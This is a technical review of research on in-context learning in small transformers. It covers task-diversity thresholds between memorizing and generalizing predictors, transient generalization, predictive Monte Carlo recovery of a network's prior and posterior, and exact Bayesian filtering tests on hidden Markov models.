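Raventós and colleagues trained their main network, which had eight layers, on 500,000 batches of 256 sequences. With pools of up to about 64 tasks, its errors closely matched those of the memorizing predictor, which were low on tasks from the pool and high on new ones. As the pool grew further, the network's error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, much faster than the memorizing predictor's error did.

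The researchers then trained the networks on more sequences from the same pools. With pools of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training brought the networks closer to the memorizing predictor, as one would expect from more practice on the same tasks. With pools of 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, it brought them closer to ridge regression instead. The task-diversity threshold lies between these two sizes, and it was the same whether the researchers enlarged the batches or trained for more steps.

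The threshold depends on the network and on the problem. For a smaller network with four layers, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training four times as long did not change this. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered it but also made predictions worse. With 16 and 32 regression weights instead of eight, the threshold rose to roughly 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible regression weights, which is exponential in the number of weights. The main network's threshold falls between the sizes of Liu and colleagues' two pools, 4,096 and 65,536 tasks. This may help explain why their larger pool gave better error bars under unfamiliar noise, although their networks were different.

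These results are puzzling because the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training data, yet a network above the threshold has a higher loss, and more training does not bring it to the memorizing solution. The network could not succeed on new tasks if it reached that optimum. Too few examples per task does not explain the gap, since the main network saw about 3,900 sequences from each task when trained on 32,768 tasks.

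To test whether the network simply stores the pool imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues replaced each list in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small normal distribution centred on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between two lists from the pool. These tasks are far from any in training. The network did as badly on them as the memorizing predictor when the pool had 32 tasks, but as well as ridge regression when it had 32,768.

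### Generalizing first, memorizing later

With pools of intermediate size, a network can behave first like ridge regression and later in training like the memorizing predictor. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this transient generalization, which Panwar and colleagues had noticed earlier, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on pools ranging from one task to 32,768. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. With 182 or 256 tasks, the networks ended up between the two predictors, and with 362 or more they reached ridge regression and stayed there. Aswadi and colleagues found both the effect of pool size and transient generalization in samples that networks generated.

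Carroll and colleagues explain the sequence as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They borrow a formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes how a Bayesian posterior over a network's weights shifts as data accumulate. After n training samples, the log odds of the generalizing solution against the memorizing one are approximately

(λ_mem − λ_gen) ln n − (L_gen − L_mem) n

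Here L is a solution's average loss and λ is its local learning coefficient, roughly the number of parameters it effectively uses. The memorizing solution has a lower loss, and with a large enough pool it is also more complex. Since n grows faster than ln n, the odds favour the simpler solution at first and the memorizing solution later. For example, suppose memorizing uses 50 more effective parameters and lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per sample. The odds then favour memorizing after about 55,000 samples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats, as it might with a larger pool, this takes about 670,000 samples.

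To check this explanation, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for trained networks from the average rise in loss when the weights moved slightly away from their trained values. The estimate for memorizing networks rose with the size of the pool and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about the point where transient generalization began. It stopped rising above 32 tasks, however, so these networks may have only partly approximated the memorizing predictor. The formula also describes Bayesian inference over weights, whereas the networks learned by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, so Carroll and colleagues treat it as an analogy. The analogy fails in one important respect, because it implies that every network will eventually memorize, but networks with large pools never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity or too little training as possible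 reasons.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a simplified model in which the error on new tasks rises during training for small pools and falls steadily for large ones. A network that has started to memorize keeps some of its earlier ability. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that removing memorized information from such a network closed about half of the gap to its best earlier performance on new tasks.

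### A formula for the network's output

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to predict what a network will output. They trained transformers on pools of regression tasks, on a classification problem, and on pools of urns. In the urn problem, each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one urn, and the network must predict the next colour. They modelled the output as a weighted average:

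output = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

In the two-weight example, p = 1/2 would give an estimate of 0.68. The value of p depends on the pool and on N, the number of training steps:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) ln 2

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. The term containing ΔL is the evidence for memorizing, and it grows with training. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each complexity as the smallest file size they got by compressing the code and data that the predictor needs. A larger pool delays memorization in two ways. It increases K_mem, because the memorizing predictor needs the whole pool, and it reduces ΔL, because the two predictors become more alike.

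The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of some of their networks and used the fitted formula to predict the outputs of the rest. They repeated this for 72 combinations of problem, network width, sequence length and number of dimensions, with 11 training runs for each. In regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs on average. For urns, the mean rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97, and for classification the mean agreement was 0.92. The formula also implies that the time until memorization takes over grows more than proportionally with the size of the pool. The urn networks followed this prediction, except for the last two transitions observed.

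This is impressive for three fitted numbers, though the formula already contains the right answer for both extremes. The hard part is predicting when and how quickly a network moves between them. The growth of the transition time is stronger evidence than the overall fit, because it is a specific prediction of the formula that could have been wrong.

The weakest assumption is the measure of complexity, because the size of a compressed program may not match how hard it is for a transformer to carry out the same calculation. In three of the classification conditions, the measure gave clearly wrong results for small pools, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

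The formula also departs from ordinary Bayesian inference by letting evidence grow only as N^(1−α), instead of counting every training sequence in full. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed α, the formula predicted memorization much too early. Even with α in the formula, the networks often levelled off before they fully matched the memorizing predictor. Lowering the learning rate during training could prevent this, but the result was sensitive to small changes in the schedule.

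The formula also uses the same p for every sequence, whereas a full Bayesian calculation would update p as the examples arrive. This simplification matters for uncertainty on new tasks. In the two-weight example, ten examples averaging 0.5 are about 41 times more probable under the normal prior than under the pool, which is good reason to suspect that the task is new. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so they did not test whether a network's balance between the predictors shifts in response to such evidence.

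Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that the task-diversity threshold is permanent. In their formula, memorizing eventually dominates if it has any advantage in loss, although this can take extremely long. Some of their regression networks, trained on 256 or 512 tasks, still generalized well after 100,000 steps. These networks were moving closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorizing one. They argue that Raventós and colleagues missed this because they looked only at the distance to ridge regression.

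Raventós and colleagues have some evidence against this view. In their small networks, quadrupling the pool roughly doubled the number of training steps it took for predictions to come closest to ridge regression. Above 2¹⁰ tasks this pattern no longer held, and the distance to ridge regression kept falling for all two million steps. A gradual slowdown would not obviously produce such a sudden change, but a finite experiment cannot show that the networks would never have moved away from ridge regression with more training.

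### Two thresholds for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two separate thresholds. They trained a two-layer transformer on a fixed pool of ten-state Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A network can generalize by looking up what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, but to memorize, it must identify which chain in the pool produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights.

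| Chains in the pool | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorizes without learning the full generalizing solution |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalizes, then memorizes |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalizes and stays there |

The lower threshold depends on whether the network develops the ability to generalize or to memorize first. The part that generalizes takes about the same time to form whatever the size of the pool, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever develops first improves the predictions and leaves less for the other to learn. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each developed. When they slowed learning in the generalizing part, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. With exactly 94 chains, some networks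 generalized quickly and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity. The time a network spent generalizing before it memorized grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, a network trained on 6,300 chains generalizes for 25 times as long as one trained on 3,500. In a simplified model of the memorizing part, removing one layer from the component that retrieves the probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold. The memorizing solution may therefore no longer fit in the network when there are too many tasks, which would answer the question that Carroll and colleagues left open. But the figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on more chains than that might still memorize them after much longer training.

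### Learning the pool from data

The memorizing predictor has information that no network has at the start of training, namely the exact contents of the pool. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data a learner needs to acquire it. They used the urn problem, with M urns and K colours, and considered an ideal Bayesian learner that knows how the urns were made but must infer their contents from N sequences of T balls. Specifying the pool takes M(K − 1) numbers. With enough data, the ideal learner's average loss exceeds that of the memorizing predictor by about

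M(K − 1)/(2NT)

With 512 urns and 32 colours, the pool has about 16,000 unknown numbers. After ten observed balls per unknown number, the excess loss is 0.05 nats per prediction, and after 100 it is 0.005. The generalizing rule is much easier to learn. It adds one to the count of each colour and divides by the new total, which extends Laplace's rule for coins to more than two outcomes. With K colours, a learner can find this rule by estimating about K² numbers (1,024 here), however many urns there are.

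A learner facing a large pool should therefore generalize first and memorize later. One-layer transformers made this switch at the amounts of data predicted without any fitted parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that memorization is inevitable as the data grow, unless limits on the network or its training prevent it. They also object to the word "memorizing", because the predictor stores the urns rather than the training sequences and still has to infer which urn a new sequence comes from.

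This doesn't explain why a network that has not yet learned the pool should arrive at the generalizing predictor. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that in regression the generalizing predictor is approximately a simplified version of the memorizing one. In the two-weight example with x = 1, the memorizing estimate is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve that rises steeply from −1 to +1. If a learner can only fit a straight line through zero, ŵ = ay, the line with the smallest squared error on data from the pool has a = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which is exactly the generalizing predictor. The learner finds this line even though its data contain only the weights +1 and −1, because the best line depends only on the pool's mean and variance, which match those of the normal distribution.

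Turnbull and Simon analyzed training on a limited pool of tasks for kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the input instead of learning new ones. As the amount of data grows, kernel regression first learns the average task, then approximately learns the predictor that generalizes to new tasks, and finally learns the finer details that distinguish the pool from a normal distribution. In one experiment, a related method generalized almost perfectly from a pool of only four tasks in three dimensions, because the researchers had chosen tasks with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction.

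Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on three pools of 256 tasks. The pools had the same mean and variance but differed in their fourth-order statistics, which describe, among other things, how heavy the tails are. Every network first approached ridge regression. The network trained on an ordinary random pool began to memorize soonest, and the one trained on a pool with fourth-order statistics closer to those of a normal distribution began later. The network whose pool matched the normal distribution's fourth-order statistics kept generalizing throughout training. Turnbull and Simon conclude that memorization depends on how closely the pool resembles a normal distribution, not on how many tasks it has. This conclusion is a little too general, since they compared transformers at only one pool size and Gibson and colleagues found signs of a capacity limit. But their results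 show that the number of tasks alone does not determine when a network memorizes.

### Is this behaviour "non-Bayesian"?

Raventós and colleagues call networks above the threshold non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution". This is accurate, because the networks do not make the predictions that follow from a prior containing only the pool. The title of their paper omits the quoted qualification, which is misleading because ridge regression is itself exact Bayesian inference with a normal prior.

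Wurgaft and colleagues argue that a Bayesian learner can favour the generalizing predictor, even when the memorizing one has a lower training loss, if simpler predictors have a higher prior probability. Cagnetta and Christensen's ideal learner starts out uncertain about the pool, so it generalizes until it has seen enough data, even without a preference for simplicity.

Lack of data cannot explain the threshold in regression, though. A pool of 32,768 tasks with eight weights each contains about 262,000 unknown numbers, and the main network of Raventós and colleagues was trained on about two billion outputs, or nearly 8,000 for each unknown. An ideal learner would have identified the pool long before that. The network counts as Bayesian only if we assume a strong prior against complex predictors, a rule that discounts evidence, or both. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted both to the networks' behaviour,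 so their account is useful for prediction but is weaker evidence that the networks are rational.

The experiments of Gibson and colleagues are harder to explain in Bayesian terms, because slowing one part of the network's learning doubled the lower threshold without changing the data or the predictors that the network could represent. Calling this a change of prior would make the prior little more than a summary of how gradient descent behaves in that network. Naming the prior that a network's predictions match is more informative. In the two-weight example, that prior determines whether ten examples averaging 0.5 lead to a fairly uncertain estimate near 0.49 or to near certainty that the weight is 1.

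## Coins, urns and Markov chains: recovering a model's beliefs from its samples

Raventós, Wurgaft and their colleagues compared a network's predictions with those of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor to find out which prior the network had learned. This comparison can mislead, because different posteriors sometimes give the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues instead recovered the prior and posterior using only sequences the network generated. They call these the network's beliefs, meaning the probabilities its outputs imply for the latent tasks, whether or not the network represents them internally.

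### Equal predictions from different posteriors

Their example is a regression with two weights and a single observation, in which the input (1, 1) has the output 1. The two weights must add up to about 1, but the observation doesn't show how much each contributes. With a normal prior, the posterior has one peak, at (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior gives each weight a good chance of being practically zero, so its posterior favours weights with one near 1 and the other near 0. Since either weight could be the large one, the posterior mean is again (0.5, 0.5).

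For a new input (1, −1), the output is the first weight minus the second. The average prediction is 0 under both priors, but the most likely values are near 0 under the normal prior and near 1 and −1 under the spike-and-slab prior. A network that outputs only a mean would give the same answer in both cases.

A network that outputs a whole distribution would reveal the difference here, but for coins even a whole distribution is not enough, as the fair and unknown coins showed. After 5 ones in 32 flips, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/34, or 0.176, that the next flip is a one. Someone certain that the coin's bias was exactly 6/34 would give the same probability.

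Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) note in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that one can identify the distribution of a coin's bias from whole sampled sequences but not from one-step predictions. A network's predictions therefore contain information about that distribution, but recovering it requires looking at how they change over many possible continuations of a prompt.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

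A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its observations never changes its probability. The unknown coin from the first section is an example. By Laplace's rule, head-head-tail has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and head-tail-head has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The flips aren't independent, since a head raises the probability of another head, but their order gives no information about the coin's bias.

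By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one generated by drawing a distribution from a prior and then drawing every observation independently from that distribution. The prior is unique, and the drawn distribution equals the long-run frequencies of the outcomes. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the theorem concerns how a forecaster uses information, not how the data came about. An urn's contents are fixed but unknown, yet the forecaster's probabilities are the same as if someone had filled the urn at random.

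A transformer assigns a probability to every possible sequence, equal to the product of its next-token probabilities. If these sequence probabilities are exchangeable, then by the theorem they imply a prior over latent tasks.

In a Markov chain, order matters because the next state depends on the current one. The corresponding condition, Markov exchangeability, is that a sequence's probability depends only on its first state and on how often each transition occurs. For example, AABA and ABAA must be equally probable, since both start in A and contain the transitions AA, AB and BA once each. As long as the chain keeps returning to every state, a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman is the counterpart of de Finetti's, and the latent task is a table of transition probabilities.

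### The martingale property

A trained network is rarely exchangeable exactly, so statisticians have looked for weaker conditions. The best known is the martingale property: imagined future data should not shift the prediction on average. After 5 ones in 32 flips, the probability of a one is 6/34. If the next flip is a one, this rises to 7/35, and if it is a zero, it falls to 6/35. The average, weighted by how likely each flip is, equals the current prediction:

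6/34 × 7/35 + 28/34 × 6/35 = 6/34

Falck and colleagues call a violation an "introspective hallucination" because the model's predictions change on average even though it has received no new data, only its own samples.

Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/2 and moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards each outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Its prediction stays the same on average, so the martingale property holds. But recent flips count for more than old ones, so tail-head-head has a probability of 0.1136 and head-head-tail has a probability of 0.1114.

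Recovering a posterior from samples requires only that the network's predictions converge as it extends a sequence. Exchangeability and the martingale property each guarantee this, but neither is necessary. *TabMGP* (2025) likewise states that a predictive rule that violates the martingale property may still induce a valid posterior if the limit exists.

But the stronger conditions affect what the recovered distribution means. Under exchangeability, it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, a result that *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces to Joseph Doob in 1949. If only the martingale property holds, the distribution's mean still equals the network's current prediction. If the predictions merely converge, the mean can differ from the current prediction, and the distribution describes only where the predictions end up.

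### Predictive Monte Carlo

The method is called predictive Monte Carlo, and it has four steps:

1. Give the network a prompt, such as 32 coin flips, or an empty prompt to recover the prior.
2. Draw the next token at random from the network's output probabilities, add it to the sequence, and repeat until the sequence is long.
3. Estimate the latent task from the completed sequence, including the prompt. For a coin, this is the proportion of ones.
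4. Start again from the same prompt, many times over. The estimates are approximate draws from the network's posterior.

Anyone who had seen every future flip would know the coin's bias, so uncertainty about the bias is the same as uncertainty about the flips still to come. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, developed this view for statistics in general and demonstrated it on a normal distribution with an unknown mean. They extended ten observations with 1,000 samples from the exact posterior predictive distribution, estimated the mean, and repeated this many times. The estimates had almost exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, applied the same idea to sequence models, measuring epistemic uncertainty by the variation among predicted futures.

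Aswadi and colleagues first tested the method on a two-layer transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior. One prompt contained 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior for θ, the probability of a one, is Beta(6, 28), which has density proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, mean 0.176 and standard deviation 0.064. The researchers generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each and estimated θ from each one as the fraction of ones in the prompt and continuation combined. A continuation with 73 ones, for example, gives (5 + 73)/482 = 0.162. The 1,000 estimates closely followed Beta(6, 28), and those from an empty prompt closely followed the uniform prior.

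The estimates spread out because the network updates its predictions based on the flips it has already sampled. If the first few are ones, the network raises the probability of further ones, and the sequence moves towards a higher frequency of ones. A network that always output 0.176 would produce estimates with a standard deviation of only about 0.017, the sampling noise of 450 flips. The method can therefore distinguish the two forecasters whose next predictions were equal.

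It also splits the uncertainty about the next flip into two parts. The total variance is 0.176 × 0.824 = 0.145. The posterior variance of θ, 0.004, is the epistemic part, and the remaining 0.141 is aleatoric. After 32 flips, nearly all of the uncertainty about the next flip comes from chance, although the bias is still quite uncertain.

Even with a perfect predictor, stopping after 450 flips would make the standard deviation of the estimates about 3% too low, because the prompt's 32 fixed flips are still part of each sequence. Longer continuations would reduce this error but exceed the trained length, beyond which predictions can fail. Aswadi and colleagues kept every completed sequence within the trained length.

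### Results for urns, regression and Markov chains

The researchers then trained transformers on limited pools of tasks from three families: urns holding balls of 12 colours, regressions with eight weights, and Markov chains with ten states.

| | Urns | Regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent task | Proportions of the colours | Regression weights | Transition probabilities |
| Pool sizes | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
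| Length of prompt | 16 draws | 8 input–output pairs | 8 states |
| Length of continuation | 239 draws | 56 pairs | 400 states |
| Estimate of the task | Colour frequencies | Least squares | Transition frequencies, with 1 added to each count |

Regression required two changes. The method needs a distribution to sample from, so Aswadi and colleagues trained their networks to output probabilities for 256 ranges of y. The networks also don't predict the input x, so at each step of a continuation the researchers drew a new x from the normal distribution used in training and sampled only y from the network.

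With small pools (eight urns, eight regressions or four Markov chains), the priors recovered from empty prompts matched the training pool, not the broader distribution the pool was drawn from. When a prompt came from a task in the pool, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing predictor's. These matches are more direct evidence of a learned prior than similar prediction errors would be.

The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest this is because a ten-state chain has 90 free parameters, compared with 11 for an urn, even though the two networks were about the same size. Their reference posterior also ignored the information in the first state of each prompt, which may account for some of the difference.

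The researchers compared distributions across pool sizes using the energy distance. It is twice the average distance between a sample from one distribution and a sample from the other, minus the average distance between two samples from the first and the average distance between two samples from the second. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. In all three families, the recovered posteriors moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one as the pool grew. At intermediate pool sizes, the same networks showed transient generalization during training. The change with pool size was clearer in the posteriors than in the priors, because a large pool is hard to distinguish from the distribution it came from.

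For urns, the shift towards generalizing appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the predictions. This difference may not reflect an advantage of the new method, because the two measurements cover different parts of the sequence. The comparison of predictions used only the first 16 draws, where, as Aswadi and colleagues note, the network behaves more like the memorizing predictor. The recovered posterior also depends on the network's predictions for the following 239 draws. Comparing predictions at those later positions might have shown the same shift.

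### Regression prompts from outside the pool

When the network trained on eight regression tasks received a prompt from a task outside its pool, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior. Nobody can yet interpret this result. For urns and Markov chains, the match was about the same for prompts from outside the pool as for prompts from inside it.

Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and do not know which is correct. The network may really differ from both reference predictors on unfamiliar prompts. Or its predictions may not meet the method's conditions, in which case the estimates are not draws from any posterior.

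The short continuations could also contribute. Suppose the network behaved exactly like the memorizing predictor and continued the prompt with outputs from a task in its pool. The completed sequence would contain 8 pairs from the new task and 56 from the pool task, and least squares would blend the two. If a weight was 1 in the new task and −0.6 in the pool task, the estimate would average about (8 × 1 + 56 × −0.6)/64 = −0.4, although the memorizing posterior would put nearly all its probability on −0.6. This distortion largely disappears when the prompt comes from a pool task, because the continuation usually comes from the same task.

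The prompt makes up an eighth of the completed sequence in regression, about a sixteenth for urns and a fiftieth for Markov chains, so the distortion would be largest in regression, where the mismatch appeared. Estimating the weights from the generated pairs alone would show how much of the mismatch the distortion explains.

### Checking the conditions

When the recovered posterior matches a known reference, as it did for prompts from the pool, the match confirms that the method worked. But the method is most useful when there is no reference, and then the only safeguard is to check the method's conditions. Because these concern what happens as a sequence grows indefinitely, a finite test can reveal clear violations but cannot prove that the conditions hold.

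Fortini, Petrone and colleagues ran such a test in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026), using two small transformers trained on coin flips, one for 600 steps and one for 50,000. They measured drift, the average change in the prediction when the network receives one of its own samples. The martingale property requires zero drift at every step. Predictions also converge under weaker conditions, for example when the absolute drifts, averaged over sequences, have a finite sum over all steps.

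A coin flip has only two outcomes, so they could calculate each drift exactly from three predictions: the current one, the one after a head and the one after a tail. They did this for 16 generated sequences of about 10,000 flips. The average absolute drift was a few millionths for both networks and shrank roughly as 1/k^1.16 and 1/k^1.11, where k is the number of flips. The drifts have a finite sum when the exponent is above 1, so the results support using predictive Monte Carlo on these networks, though both exponents are only modestly above that threshold. Most of the flips were also beyond the 1,024 used in training.

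A network can meet the conditions and still have an incorrect posterior. For coins that nearly always land the same way, the predictions of the network trained for 600 steps converged too quickly. They implied a variance for the coin's bias that was only about 0.3 to 0.5 times the correct value, so the network was overconfident about these coins. In this case, predictive Monte Carlo would accurately recover a posterior that was too narrow.

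The test took about 640,000 runs of each network, which requires little compute for a tiny model. But with continuous outputs or varying inputs, researchers must estimate the average drift by sampling, and the sampling noise can be much larger than the drift. This noise made an earlier attempt on TabPFN, a much larger transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, inconclusive. For Markov chains, nobody has yet worked out weaker conditions like those for exchangeable sequences, so there is less to test.

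### Why the method remains untested on language models

Aswadi and colleagues leave open whether predictive Monte Carlo would work on large language models. The method needs a rule for calculating the latent task from a finished sequence, and most text has no such rule. Word and sentence order also matters in text. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that even when a prompt is just an unordered set of examples, rearranging them can change a language model's next-token probabilities. Falck and colleagues found that several language models violated the martingale property in some settings.

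Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tried a closely related procedure on two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They instructed the models to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer added to the context for the next. This avoids having to define a latent task, because the answer frequencies serve as the estimate. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

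A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. It also doesn't show that the sequences settled on the probabilities the model started with. On a test of common-sense questions, the answer that Llama's sequences favoured was correct 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked each question directly. Accuracy returned to 78% when they added five directly sampled answers to the prompt before generating the sequences.

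One possible reason is that the coin-trained network treats each sampled flip as evidence about the bias, just as it treated real flips in training, whereas a language model's earlier answers contain no new evidence about the question. The language model may instead continue whatever pattern those answers form. The correct posterior for such questions is unknown, so Kim and colleagues could compare the results only with the right answers. They found that reducing the drift did not consistently improve calibration.

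## Hypothesis elimination and hidden-state tracking: matching an exact posterior

In the tasks so far, the hidden quantity stays fixed for a whole sequence, but in a hidden Markov model it changes along the way. The process moves at random between hidden states, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. A good predictor has to update its probabilities for the current state after every symbol. Agarwal and colleagues tested small transformers on this problem and three others in work published in December 2025 and later revised. They call the tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels".

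Their main measure is the entropy error, the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's output and the entropy of the correct distribution.

### Ruling out possibilities

The first task uses random one-to-one mappings (bijections) among 20 symbols. The network receives input–output pairs and must predict the output for the next input. No two inputs share an output, so every pair rules out one output for all the other inputs. The correct distribution for a new input is uniform over the unused outputs, and after m different pairs its entropy is log₂(20 − m).

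| Pairs seen | Outputs left | Probability of each | Entropy | Drop after one more pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 18 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The entropy shrinks by one bit only at the last step, not with every pair as Agarwal and colleagues write. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, gives the correct step sizes.

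Bayes' rule over all possible mappings reduces to crossing used outputs off a list of 20 and dividing the probability equally among the rest, so a network doesn't need to represent the mappings themselves, which are far too many to store. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters learned to do this almost perfectly, with an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new mappings.

A feedforward network, which has no attention or running memory and receives the whole sequence as one flat list, had an error of 1.85 bits. Giving all 20 outputs a probability of 5% at every step would produce the same error if inputs could repeat, since the correct entropy for a repeated input is zero. If inputs never repeated, this would give an error of only 1.11 bits. So the network seems to have learned nothing from the pairs, and the test sequences seem to have included repeated inputs. The paper's description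 of the task rules out repeats, but its results list them separately.

### Tracking a hidden state

The forward algorithm computes the correct beliefs in a hidden Markov model. For each new symbol, it first allows for a possible change of state and then applies Bayes' rule to the symbol.

Suppose a machine is in state A or state B. At each step it switches state with probability 0.1, then shows a red or green light. The light is red with probability 0.2 in state A and 0.7 in state B. An observer currently gives A a probability of 0.8, and the next light is red.

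1. Allow for a switch. The probability of A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and that of B becomes 0.26.
2. Multiply by the probability of a red light in each state. This gives 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.148 for A and 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.182 for B.
3. Divide by the total, 0.33. The probability of A is now 0.45, and that of B is 0.55.

In general,

αₜ(s) ∝ E(oₜ | s) Σ T(s | s′) αₜ₋₁(s′), summed over s′

where αₜ(s) is the probability of state s after t symbols, oₜ is the latest symbol, T contains the transition probabilities and E the probabilities of the symbols in each state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes the predictive belief, held before the symbol arrives (0.74 here), from the filtering posterior, held afterwards (0.45). To predict the next light, the observer allows for another switch and gets a probability of 0.47 for red.

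The red light raised the entropy of the observer's beliefs from 0.72 to 0.99 bits because it conflicted with the evidence from the earlier lights. In the bijection task, by contrast, a new pair can only lower the uncertainty about the remaining inputs. A network that had just learned to become more confident as a sequence went on would therefore do badly on the task with the lights.

Agarwal and colleagues used five states and five symbols, and drew new transition and symbol probabilities for every sequence. Each sequence began with a header that encoded these probabilities, followed by 20 observations. They tested the trained networks on sequences of the same length and on longer ones.

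| Observations | Transformer's entropy error | Feedforward network's entropy error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (trained length) | 0.000075 bits | 0.409 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | – |
| 50 | 0.0288 bits | 0.402 bits |

Shuffling the labels of the hidden states barely changed the transformer's error, so the transformer hadn't learned a fixed meaning for each label. Five training runs from different random starting weights gave nearly identical error curves.

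The error grew smoothly beyond 20 observations, which Agarwal and colleagues take as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position. The error at 50 observations was small, at 0.029 bits, even though the network uses learned positional encodings, which caused sharp failures beyond the trained length in regression. But that error is about 380 times the error at 20 observations, and an exact recursive algorithm would be equally accurate at both lengths.

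The network cannot run the forward algorithm one symbol at a time, because each update needs the result of the previous one, and a result computed in one layer is available at later positions only in the layers above. A nine-layer transformer can do at most nine updates in sequence, so to process 50 observations it must combine evidence from many of them at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues modified the equations for optimal prediction to account for what attention can compute. The modified equations predicted the attention patterns and intermediate representations that transformers develop.

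### How far the numbers can be trusted

The header contains the transition and symbol probabilities, so the network does not have to learn how the process works. The task tests filtering, which means inferring the current state of a known process. A forecaster of real events usually has the harder task of inferring both the process and its state from the same data. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit, claiming exact inference for filtering and elimination but not for choosing among models.

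The entropy error also does not measure which outcomes the network favours. The distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have the same entropy, so a network that confused the first symbol with the third would have no entropy error. The researchers therefore also measured the KL divergence between the network's output and the correct distribution. It averaged 0.00082 nats for new inputs in the bijection task and 0.00011 nats in the hidden-state task.

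Two of the figures reported for the hidden-state task conflict. The researchers report an average total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2), or 0.0074 for the stated KL divergence. Some people define the distance as twice this quantity, but that would raise the limit only to 0.015. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, or they come from different networks or test data. A distance of 0.018 also seems too large given the tiny entropy error. For example, moving 0.018 of probability from an outcome at 0.5 to one at 0.2 changes the entropy by about 0.02 bits, almost 300 times the reported error.

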